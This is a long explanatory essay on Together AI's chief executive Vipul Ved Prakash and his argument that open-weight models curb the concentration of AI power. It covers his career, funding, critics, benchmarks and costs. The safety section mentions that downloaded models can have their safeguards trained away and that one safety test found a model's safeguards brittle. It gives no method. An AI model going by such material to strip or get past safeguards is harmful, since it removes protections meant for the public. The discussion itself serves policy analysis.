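# Vipul Ved Prakash on open-source AI, competition and the concentration of power

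## Who Prakash is and what he means by open AI

Vipul Ved Prakash is a software engineer and entrepreneur. He is the co-founder and chief executive of Together AI, a cloud company that runs and customizes AI models for other businesses. He argues that a few companies should not control AI, and that the remedy is open models. Anyone can download and run an open model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. He also says that open models now cost businesses far less than closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and that a business can adapt an open model and own the result.

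### Razor, Cloudmark, Topsy and Apple

Prakash worked on open software long before he worked on AI. In May 2000 he released Vipul's Razor, a spam filter that pooled its users' judgments (*Vipul's Razor / News*). He explained in *Interview with Vipul Ved Prakash* (Haskins, 2005) that when a user reports a message as spam, the software reduces it to a signature, or fingerprint, and sends that to a server. A trust system gives more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports other trusted users agreed with. If a signature passes a confidence threshold, it goes into a catalogue that every participating mail program can check new mail against. The code carries the Artistic License, an open-source license, according to SourceForge's *Vipul's Razor* page.

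In September 2001 Prakash and Jordan Ritter, a co-founder of Napster, started Cloudmark, which sold spam filters that used the same network and reports as the free Razor software. Prakash said the free software was about 90% accurate and two of the paid products were 98% accurate or better. When Haskins asked about a complaint that Cloudmark was making money from data supplied by Razor's users, Prakash answered that reports from free and paying users went through one trust system, and that both groups got a better filter as a result. He added that people no longer had reason to fear the free software would disappear or turn commercial, because new versions kept coming out.

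That answer, from January 2005, covered the software but not the service behind it. From 2003 a license had restricted other companies that wanted to build the Razor service into their products, and Prakash did not announce the end of that license until May 2006. Cloudmark continued to run the servers and kept the right to cut off anyone who abused them. Anyone could read and change the code on the user's side, but it needed servers whose terms Cloudmark set. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*, Prakash has since described Cloudmark as "building both an open side of it and a commercial product around it", which also fairly describes Together AI.

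The security company Proofpoint later acquired Cloudmark, according to Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Vipul Ved Prakash*. By 2007 Prakash had founded Topsy, a search engine for social media, which Apple bought in 2013 for more than $200 million. He stayed at Apple as a senior director in charge of search and AI work for Siri, according to HumanX's speaker biography, *Vipul Prakash*. Apple is among the most closed technology companies. When the Latent Space hosts asked what he had learned there, Prakash talked about making complicated technology simple to use. He also recalled that his team used deep learning to write a question-answering system in a week, and that it did far better than an elaborate system built on older search techniques. This was one of the experiences that convinced him how important deep learning would become.

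### What Together AI sells

Prakash founded Together AI in June 2022 with Ce Zhang, Percy Liang and Chris Ré, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported. Liang and Ré are professors at Stanford, and Zhang, the chief technology officer, also came from academic research. The company's main business is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. SiliconANGLE's *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud* (2026) reports that customers can send requests to a shared model that Together AI keeps running, rent dedicated machines, or submit non-urgent work for as little as half the price. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data, or rent clusters of up to thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) to train models themselves.

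The shared service charges by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Together AI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the model Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in November 2026. At those prices, a request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 1,000-token answer would cost three cents. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made that model, and most of what Together AI serves also comes from other developers. The menu on Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* lists Kimi, GLM, Qwen and Llama, as well as Gemma and gpt-oss from Google and OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed.

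Any competitor can download the same weights, so Together AI has to earn its margin by running them faster or more cheaply. One of its methods is speculative decoding, in which a small model quickly drafts an answer and the large model checks and corrects it. This takes less time than having the large model write everything. The company's annual bookings, the value of what customers have signed up for, passed $1.15 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

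### Weights, open weights and open source

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to Anthropic or one of its cloud partners and receive text back, but they have no copy of the model, so they cannot keep using it if Anthropic withdraws it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its weights can be downloaded. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it, and others can pay Together AI or one of its rivals to do either.

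In the strict sense, open-source AI requires the developer to release not only the weights but also the code and the information about training data that others would need to study and rebuild the model. The Olmo models, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, are among the few that meet this standard. Carnegie India (2026) points out that open-weight developers typically withhold their training data, code and methods but still market their models as "open-source". The label has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act contains exemptions for open-source models. Even the strict definition doesn't cover every part of an AI system. A Carnegie Endowment podcast lists seven components that can each be more or less open, including computing power, system prompts and labor.

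Together AI's early work shows why the missing pieces matter. Zhang told Latent Space that when Meta published its first Llama model, it described the training data in some detail in its paper but did not release the data. Together AI used the description to assemble a best-effort copy, which it released as RedPajama. Other groups then cleaned and extended the dataset, which they could not have done with the model's weights alone.

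Prakash uses "open-source" and "open-weight" interchangeably, and when he says "open source" he probably means "open-weight". In Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), he listed DeepSeek, Nemotron, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM as "open-weights models". A week later, in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026), he spoke of "almost a stampede towards open-weights models" and, in the next sentence, of tokens "being processed through open-source models".

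The difference hardly matters for most of his case. A customer who wants a lower price, a choice of where the model runs or the freedom to fine-tune it needs only the weights and a license that permits the use. The difference matters more for his 2023 promise that open models would give people "greater ability to understand, inspect, and utilize AI", because someone with only the weights can test a model and probe its internals but cannot find out what data it was trained on.

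### His statements from 2023 to 2026

The earliest of Prakash's main statements is the blog post *Together's $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform* (Prakash, 2023), which announced the company's first large investment on May 15, 2023 and set out the basis of his argument. He wrote that AI was centralizing in a few corporations because of "the vast expense of high-end GPU clusters needed for training", and that society needed "open and decentralized alternatives". He said Together would help create open models that "outrival" closed ones. The company had already released two open models, GPT-JT and OpenChatKit, as well as RedPajama.

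Six months later, Prakash added ownership to his account of open AI. In Together AI's *Our $102.5M Series A* (November 29, 2023), he wrote that businesses wanted to avoid lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because leaving would cost too much. He said Together AI's customers "own the result of their investment in AI" and could take their models to any other platform. The post opens with the belief that "the future of AI is open source", but near the end he says he expects proprietary and open models to exist side by side.

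In the Latent Space interview of February 2024, Prakash described Together AI's purpose as "open source, independent, user-owned AI systems". He said the big labs had built platforms for their own models, while Together AI was a platform "for everything else", meaning open models and the models that companies build and keep for themselves. On this view, a private model that its user owns counts as a success even if nobody else sees the weights, which suggests that he worries more about dependence on the labs than about secrecy. He also said that Together AI publishes much of its research but holds back parts of its inference software, because having the best version "gives us a competitive advantage".

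In the next long interview, Grit's *#200 CEO & Co-Founder Together AI, Vipul Ved Prakash w/ Bucky Moore* (2024), released on July 22, Prakash said the world was doing "maybe 0.1 percent" of the AI it would be doing in ten years. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Vipul Ved Prakash*, a compilation of Prakash's sayings, attributes to the same episode the remark that companies with data "want to own the model bits", which closed developers can hardly hand over. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits what he had written the year before.

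By July 1, 2026, Prakash's emphasis had moved to money. The Together AI post on the Series C funding repeats the founding belief that AI should be "not controlled by a handful of companies", but most of its argument is about what companies pay once AI agents do routine work, and what they can save with open models, which he wrote had closed the quality gap. The word "decentralized", prominent in 2023, does not appear in the post. He was bolder in the press release, which Verdict quoted: "The future of AI won't be owned by a few companies."

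In his RAISE Summit interview with SiliconANGLE, recorded in Paris the same month, Prakash also discussed the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it in a loop. He said that a company that builds its own harness can swap one model for another at almost no cost, and that the models it has adapted become part of its intellectual property.

### His stake in the argument

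Prakash profits if people accept this case. Every company that leaves a closed model for an open one is a possible customer of Together AI, and a firm that sells computing does better when its customers can get the model they need for free. In July 2026, Together AI raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion, including the new money, according to its lawyers at Latham & Watkins (2026). Aramco Ventures, the investment arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, led the round, and Nvidia took part. The table's figures for earlier rounds come from the company's announcements, Latent Space, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web's *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C* and the market-research firm Sacra.

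| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | $20 million | Lux Capital | – |
| November 2023 | $102.5 million | Kleiner Perkins | $360–565 million (estimates) |
| March 2024 | about $100 million | Salesforce Ventures | $1.25 billion |
| February 2025 | $305 million | General Catalyst, with Prosperity7 (Aramco) | $3.3 billion |
| July 2026 | $800 million | Aramco Ventures | $8.3 billion |

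Nvidia has the most complicated role. It has been an investor in Together AI since 2023, supplies the chips that run its cloud, and makes Nemotron, one of the models Prakash recommends.

He has also made his case mostly in friendly settings. Three of the six statements are funding announcements on the company's own blog. The host of Grit works for Kleiner Perkins, which invested in Together AI. The other guest, Bucky Moore, also worked there and had joined Together AI's board after the investment. Together AI was a top-tier sponsor of the RAISE Summit, according to its events page. Prakash was interviewed there on a SiliconANGLE program that was a paid media partner of the event, though SiliconANGLE says sponsors have no editorial control.

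Some of what he said in Paris shows why his claims need checking. He said Together AI had gone from 30 billion tokens a month to over 400 trillion in nine months, an increase of about 13,000 times. The Next Web, citing data the company took from the model marketplace OpenRouter, reported that use of open-source models on the platform had tripled in a year. The two figures may measure different things, but the starting point is odd in itself. Even at $10 per million, 30 billion tokens would bring in only $300,000 a month, very little for a company that investors had already valued at $3.3 billion. He may have misspoken. He also said that customers have "complete control" over where their data sits and what happens to it. In November 2026, Together AI told customers in *Security event* (2026) about a leak involving some of the prompts they had sent to its shared service that June and July.

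Prakash's commercial interest is a reason to give his word less weight as evidence, but it has no bearing on whether open models are cheaper or whether a few labs hold too much power. His interest and his beliefs are also hard to separate, because he was publishing open software more than twenty years before he had an AI cloud to sell. One of his claims is that customers are free to take a model elsewhere, which could reduce his own revenue. Outsiders can check much of the rest, since token prices are public and anyone with the hardware can download the weights and test them. The savings he reports for his customers are harder to verify, because they rest largely on records that only Together AI and those customers hold.

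## How open models are supposed to keep a few labs from controlling AI

Prakash has never set out his case against concentration in one place, but his statements from 2023 and 2024 form a single argument. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of expensive chips, so only a few corporations can do it. Lack of money keeps others out, since most of the data is freely available. If researchers make training cheaper and developers share their models' weights, many more people can build AI, and everyone else gets an alternative to the big labs.

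### The steps of the argument

In the seed announcement of May 2023, Prakash wrote that the open community had led AI research for decades but now "had limited agency" over what came next. He gave the technical reason in his Latent Space interview, saying that "we've never had algorithms that improve in capabilities with scale out". Research on scaling laws had found that models improve steadily as developers add computing power. If more chips reliably produce a better model, the richest companies can stay ahead by buying more of them.

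Prakash argued that data gives these labs no such protection, because developers build the models from "a subset of the web", which others can collect too. This part of his argument is weaker. In the same interview, his co-founder Ce Zhang said that many organizations hold good training data that is not public, and that developers of open models need some way to reach it. One of the hosts added that Reddit and Stack Overflow had shut off access to theirs. Prakash agreed that this was "a big open problem" and suggested a marketplace for data. That might be fairer to the people who wrote the material, but it would also let rich labs buy more data than others can.

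Prakash's conclusion is fairly modest. In its Series A post, Together AI expects proprietary and open models to coexist, and calls for a future that "has choice and options". The labs don't have to lose for that to happen, because open models only have to be good enough that people can use them instead.

### Training on scattered computers

Together AI first tried to lower the cost of training. Prakash told Latent Space that the early plan was to use "GPUs around the internet", which would be cheaper than a purpose-built cluster. The difficulty is the data these GPUs have to send each other. When many machines train one model, each processes different text and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy of the model gets the same update.

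For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per number. Sending it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 112 seconds, during which an expensive chip may sit idle. Over 10,000 exchanges, the waiting adds up to 13 days. If the machines can compress the gradient 100-fold, each exchange takes about one second and the total falls to around three hours.

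They can do this by sending only some of the numbers and rounding those off. Jue Wang and colleagues, including Zhang and his co-founders Percy Liang and Chris Ré, combined several such methods in *CocktailSGD* (2023). They compressed the traffic up to 117-fold while fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion weights, and at 500 megabits per second, fine-tuning took only about 1.2 times as long as in a data center. Together AI had already released GPT-JT in November 2022, a 6-billion-weight model that it had fine-tuned over 1-gigabit links. GPT-JT came close to much larger models on a test of sorting texts into categories.

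These achievements were in fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. GPT-JT started from GPT-J, which the volunteer group EleutherAI had trained on chips that Google lent it. Models have also grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. By the same arithmetic, one uncompressed exchange for a model that size would take more than 12 hours, and one compressed 100-fold would still take seven and a half minutes.

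RedPajama gave developers free training data. The first dataset copied the recipe for Meta's Llama, and Together AI then released RedPajama-INCITE, a pair of models with 3 and 7 billion weights. RedPajama-V2 followed later in 2023, with 30 trillion tokens and about 40 ready-made quality scores. Developers could use the scores to choose their own filter instead of accepting Together AI's, and Zhang said that about 20 lines of code would approximate the filter behind C4, an earlier dataset from Google. Together AI reported 1.2 million downloads in a month in its Series A post. But Prakash had said that data was not the main obstacle, and people who downloaded RedPajama still needed a computing cluster.

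Another limit of cheaper training as a remedy for concentration is that the big labs can use it too. According to the Series A post, OpenAI and Anthropic use FlashAttention-2, a faster way to do one of a language model's main calculations, which Together AI's chief scientist Tri Dao developed with collaborators. Suppose a method like this doubles what every chip can do. A startup with 1,000 chips now has the equivalent of 2,000, and a lab with 100,000 has the equivalent of 200,000. The startup can build something it couldn't before, which increases choice, but the lab still has 100 times as much computing power.

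### From scattered chips to data centers

By the time of the Latent Space interview in February 2024, Together AI had 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs, nearly all of them Nvidia's data-center chips. Prakash still called the cloud "disaggregated" and "decentralized", but he now meant that it combined data centers in several places, some belonging to partners such as Crusoe and Vultr, into a single service. He expected the industry to sell four to five million GPUs that year. He calculated that, in clusters of 512 to 1,000, they would supply only 4,000 to 8,000 companies, which he called "in some ways a very small number".

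In July 2026 Prakash announced that Together AI had secured commitments for more than 500 megawatts of computing capacity, which its new investors would finance separately. That month he also told SiliconANGLE that serving open models had "become a compute-bound business". Access to computing power, the barrier he had set out to lower, now limits his own company's growth. The models he recommended in the July announcement all came from other developers. His argument now depends mostly on developers with large clusters choosing to release their model weights, and little on cheap training over the internet.

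### What open weights democratize

Prakash makes broad claims about who benefits. The Series A post says the company wants "any researcher or developer to participate in shaping our AI future". According to Verdict, he told the press in 2026 that "millions of developers and businesses" would build AI. *Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, offers a way to test these claims. It separates four meanings of "democratising": wider access to using AI, to developing it, to its profits and to decisions about its governance.

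Open weights do the most to reduce a few labs' control over the use of AI. On the marketplace OpenRouter, the open-source share of processing rose from 34% in January 2026 to 65% in June, according to a Citi analysis cited in The Star's *As companies race for cheaper AI options, this startup pitches a solution* (2026). OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so the share across the whole market is probably lower. People also seldom run open models themselves. Even compressed to four bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and need about 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to hold it, so most people will rent it from a company like Together AI.

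Open models also help with development, to a limited extent. Prakash told Latent Space that the five most-used models on Together AI's inference service were probably all versions that customers had fine-tuned, and that customers were also running more than 20 large model-building projects on the platform. Fine-tuning lets thousands of companies adapt a model for their own purposes, but someone else has already decided what the base model learned.

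Open models spread the profits among more companies, but they don't give the public a share. Businesses that use open models keep what they save, and the companies that host the models can become very valuable. The Star reported that investors valued Together AI's rival Baseten at $13 billion, and that Cerebras, another competitor, was worth around $50 billion on the stock market.

Open weights barely change how AI is governed. Moonshot decides what goes into Kimi and whether to release the next version, and Together AI decides which models to offer. A user who dislikes their decisions can alter a copy or pick another model. That freedom is useful, but it gives users no say in what the developers do next. Chatham House argues that only measures to "decentralize and democratize access to, and use of" AI can reduce the concentration of power. Open weights are such a measure, but they do more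 to democratize access and use than governance.

### Who owns the chips

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have made the best-known case against arguments like Prakash's. In *Open for Business* (2023), they trace how large technology companies absorbed open source and used it for their own purposes, and argue that "open" AI barely changes who holds power in the industry. A few companies still control the chips, large datasets and cloud computing that any model needs, no matter who has the weights. Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in an interview for the AI Now Institute (2026) that open source was arguably decentralizing for ordinary software but is not for AI.

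The contrast with software is a good one. An open-source text editor can run on an old laptop, so sharing the code gives people nearly everything they need to use it, whereas Kimi K3 is useless without a rack of chips. Prakash's own spam filter was closer to Kimi K3, since its open code depended on servers that his company ran.

The list of companies now defending open weights also gives the critics some support. On July 24, 2026, amid talk of American restrictions, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's early copy has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Together AI signed later, and by August 3 there were more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and Google. The letter says open weights keep the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". But several of the signatories sell chips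 or cloud computing, and free models increase demand for both. These companies are unlikely to have signed if they thought open weights threatened that business.

Myers West would change the market structure directly. In *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, she calls for antitrust enforcement, utility-style regulation and "structural separation in cloud", which would stop companies from owning both the cloud and the businesses that depend on it.

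The best reply on Prakash's behalf is that a credible alternative limits what a closed lab can do, even if Nvidia still makes the chips and sells as many as before. When several hosts serve the same open weights, they compete on price. If customers can switch to those hosts, a closed lab can charge extra only for whatever makes its model better or more convenient, and a customer whose lawful use it forbids can do the work elsewhere. Decagon, which makes customer-service software, already splits its work between closed models and open ones on Together AI.

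Open models can limit the labs' power only where they can do the job. An AI investor told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, and that the other 5% might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. If this guess, from someone with money in the industry, proves right, the labs will lose their pricing power over routine work but keep it over the hardest problems, such as scientific research and computer security, where control of AI may matter most. Prakash therefore has a stronger case that open models will prevent high prices than that they will keep the most powerful technology from being held by a few companies.

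Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, is more worried about the second problem. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) objects to a handful of companies deciding who can work at the frontier. He rejects "openness at all costs" and proposes a research commons "with the resources to compete". The open letter likewise asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. Supporters and critics of open weights thus agree that weights alone are not enough.

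Together AI is only partly open, since it keeps private some of the roughly 50 techniques in its inference software. Prakash told Latent Space that releasing everything would add little because good open alternatives existed, and that a piece "closed for today" might be open in six months. Zhang distinguished ideas, which he thought should always be open, from software tied closely to the company's own cloud. Keeping some software private is ordinary business sense, and it does not trap customers, who can take an open model to another host. But closed labs reason the same way about their weights. If one host's private software became much better than everyone else's, that host would gain some of the power that open weights took from the labs.

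### Who keeps releasing the weights

The argument depends on a steady supply of new open models, which comes from a small group of companies. Chinese companies make four of the five model families that Prakash named in his July 2026 announcement, and the fifth is Nvidia's Nemotron. Axios found that the five most-used models on OpenRouter that month were all Chinese and open-weight. Together AI has a formal partnership with Moonshot to offer each new Kimi model as it appears, and also serves Hy4 from Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies.

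These companies release weights for their own reasons. Scientific American suggests that for Moonshot, a release can spread a model far beyond the company's own computers and help it compete with American labs that keep their weights private. Those are good reasons for a challenger, but a company that had caught up, or that needed more revenue from its best model, might keep its next model private. Customers could still use the weights already released, which nobody can take back, but they would be left with an aging model while the closed ones improved.

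Governments could also interrupt the supply of open models. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*, reported growing speculation that the Trump administration might restrict them, partly to counter the popularity of Chinese ones. As Axios noted in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), American regulators can't directly control what a Chinese lab releases. They have much more power over an American company that hosts it, such as Together AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, nearly 200 startups warned that a ban on Chinese open weights would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic. Their warning also shows how much their independence from American labs depends on a few companies in China.

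Some experts also worry, The Star reports, that Chinese developers have connections to their government and have illicitly used American technology. One disputed practice is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The open letter defends distillation as a normal technique but condemns "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". To the extent that open models are trained on the outputs of closed ones, they depend on the labs they are supposed to keep in check.

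### Weights that nobody can recall

The main safety objection is that a release is permanent. If a closed lab discovers that criminals are using its model, it can block their accounts or change the model. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on other people's machines, and they can train away its safeguards. A host can watch for abuse on its own service, but not on anyone else's.

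Prakash does not appear to have commented publicly on misuse, safety rules or limits on Chinese models. The nearest thing is the open letter Together AI signed, which concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions "are difficult to trace or reverse".

The concern grew in 2026 as open models became more capable. *Security Stress Test*, by the safety research group FAR.AI, found DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards brittle. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* says Kimi K3 leads a group of Chinese models that are sophisticated at coding but lack guardrails, and that this combination has alarmed national security officials.

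The letter's reply is that concentration is dangerous too. Closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Defenders also need models as capable as those attackers use. Percy Liang, Prakash's co-founder, has put both sides more evenly. He wrote with Kapoor, Bommasani and other colleagues that a closed path could bring "a concentration of power never before seen in the history of capitalism", while open models "might be easier for bad actors to misuse".

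Both dangers are real, but they differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. A government can break up or regulate a company that has grown too powerful, as long as the government is still the stronger of the two, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The case for openness is therefore strongest for models whose abilities are already widespread, and weakest for the first model with a dangerous new ability. Keeping such a model closed for a while would give defenders time to prepare, but it would also leave the most powerful systems with the few companies that Prakash does not want in control.

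Mandatory safety testing is one possible compromise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but that it is hard to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use. He wants all models, open and closed, to pass safety tests before release, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). He also has a commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, and that critics accused it of protecting its closed models from competition.

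Testing before release makes particular sense for open weights, because no one can stop them once they are out. It would be much less useful against developers in countries that don't require it. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, prefers "permissionless innovation" with targeted safeguards, and Axios read his response to Kimi K3 as a warning that America was creating approval requirements that China would ignore. A large lab could also afford an expensive approval process more easily than a small developer could, so a rule meant to make open models safer might leave fewer companies able to release them.

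## Whether open models match closed ones and cost less

An open model is a real alternative to the big labs' models only if it does a customer's work well enough and is cheap enough to make switching worthwhile. Prakash says open models now meet both conditions. His claims about their quality have become stronger over the years, and his figures for the savings vary widely.

### From "outrival" to "closed the quality gap"

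In 2023 Prakash hoped that open models would one day "outrival" closed ones. A colleague wrote in Together AI's *The Frontier is Open* (2025) that open models already led in some areas, including coding models small enough for a laptop. But the colleague conceded that closed models were ahead in "reasoning and multimodality" (multimodality is the ability to handle images and sound as well as text).

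Prakash made no such exceptions in his Together AI post of July 1, 2026. He wrote that open models from five families, among them DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, "have closed the quality gap" with the best closed ones, but he gave no test scores. Two weeks earlier, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) had compared models' scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of difficult tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, which matched a closed model from 3.4 months before but was well behind the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 60.

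The claim soon came closer to being true. By July 17, Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was within three points of Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it did not stay that close.

### How far behind they are

Researchers measure the gap by how many points the best closed model leads by today, or by how many months ago a closed model was as good as the best open one. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found in October 2025 that open models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points. By May 2026 it put the lag at four months and 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi, scored 158.

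The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of six to seven months in computer security and about seven months in reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put the security lag at four to seven months.

In late October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index. The new version gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and 60% of it uses unpublished questions or answers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 46. The gap was 3 points on the old version, so the change of tests added 9 of the 12 points.

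Developers may have trained their models on tasks that resemble the public tests, which would have inflated the old scores. The new index also includes more laboratory-style science, where open models are weak. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed 34% of the tasks in one science test, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet Kimi had the highest score of any model, open or closed, on a test of working in a computer terminal.

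Kimi was also far ahead of the other open models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which belong to two of the five families Prakash named, both scored 32. Claude Haiku 5.5, the least capable model in Anthropic's current range, scored 36.

In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The gap is now about 19 points. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days. Both measurements can be right, because Kimi took about three months to reach a level that a closed model had already reached, and the closed labs made a great deal of progress in the meantime.

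Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. A closed lab pulls ahead with a breakthrough, then others work out how it was done and catch up. They found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current period of AI agents, the open model Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But both figures measure the time taken to match the first closed model of each period, and by then the closed labs had released better ones. The trend suggests that customers of open models will wait less and less time for a given ability, but not that the gap will close.

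### Good enough for a customer's task

Many businesses don't need the best model. If a customer-service agent already handles nearly every refund request correctly, a model that is better at research physics adds little. An open model can therefore reach parity with a closed one on a customer's task without reaching parity at the frontier, which would require matching it on the hardest work too.

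Prakash's evidence is about customers' tasks. He says companies that build with open models get "equal or better performance", and the one he names, Decagon, makes customer-service software. Many of these companies first adapt the model to their own work. At Together AI's rival Fireworks (2026), 95% of the tokens come from models specialized in this way. A specialized model can match a much stronger general one on its own task, but this doesn't make open models as good as the best closed ones overall.

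In October 2026, Together AI launched Together Link, which lets programmers use open models inside coding tools such as Claude Code. By default, software picks a model for each request. If the programmer has an Anthropic account key, the software sends the most difficult requests to Claude Opus, according to the Together AI changelog. Together AI would have little reason to build this feature if open models were as good as Claude Opus at everything.

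Benchmarks can also make an open model look more useful than it is. Kimi K3 may have beaten Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better software around it. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how they perform in real users' sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026).

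### What sets the price

The cost of running a model depends first on its size, and especially on how many of its weights are active. Most large models now use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A chip does roughly two calculations per active weight for each token, so fewer active weights mean less computation. Together AI charges $1.20 per million output tokens for Reflection's Beam 1.0 (23 billion active weights), $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark Open (42 billion) and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

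The cost per token also depends on how busy the hardware is, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. Suppose a group of chips costs $50 an hour and can produce 10 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then costs $5 at full use and $10 at half use. Hosts therefore try to process many customers' requests together and keep their machines busy.

Competition among hosts then pushes the price toward this running cost. A closed lab has no rival selling the same model, and its prices also have to help pay for research and training. Companies that host open models can leave most of those research and training costs to the developer.

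The price difference between open and closed models can change. In October 2026, Together AI raised the price of Kimi K3 by 11%. In November, Anthropic charged 20% less for Fable 5.2 than for the previous version.

### Six times cheaper, or sixty

In his July post, Prakash wrote that companies using open models "routinely achieve 6x to 20x lower costs". In a SiliconANGLE interview published two weeks later, he put the difference at six to 60 times. Both ranges are possible, but they depend heavily on which models he is comparing.

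Artificial Analysis (2026) published the average cost of a task in its index that same month. Fable 5 cost $2.75. The open GLM-5.2 cost $0.32, about a ninth as much, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04, making it 69 times cheaper than Fable 5. Kimi K3, the open model closest to Fable 5 in quality, cost $0.94, about a third as much as Fable 5. It also cost nearly as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that scored slightly higher.

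Later comparisons between the best open and closed models give similar results. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists the model at $2.11 per task on the old index, where it was 3 points behind the leader. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 2.8 times as much, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. A customer who wants nearly the best quality can therefore expect to save about two-thirds. Paying a sixth of the price or less usually means accepting a weaker model, which is fine if the task is easy enough.

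Customers can also save money while staying with closed models. In October GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 on the new index at $1.27 per task, about an eighth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Opus 5.5 costs a tenth as much when set to reason less, and it still scores 35, more than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A company that cuts its bill to a sixth by moving from the most expensive closed model to a small open one might have saved as much by moving to a cheaper closed one.

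Prakash wrote that Decagon "reduced its inference costs sixfold after moving to Together AI". He didn't say which model Decagon used before, how much it used that model, or how it checked that quality hadn't dropped. It's also unclear whether the figure refers to the cost of each conversation or to the whole bill. The saving could have come from a smaller model, from Together AI's faster software or from both. Decagon is the only example in the post, and its saving is at the bottom of both his ranges.

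Together AI claims a smaller saving for coding, where its *Together Link* page advertises a cut in spending of "over 50%", or a little more than twofold. Some customers will also pay extra for control over their data, the other advantage Prakash stresses. Together AI charges 25% more to keep processing in the United States, which would reduce a sixfold saving to 4.8-fold.

### A worked example

An AI agent works in many small steps, and at each step the model processes the job's whole history again. The host can store and reuse its earlier calculations, so it charges much less for this "cached" input. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Together AI charges $0.20 per million cached input tokens, $2 per million new input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An agent job that used 18 million cached input tokens, 2 million new ones and 0.5 million output tokens would cost $3.60 + $4 + $5 = $12.60.

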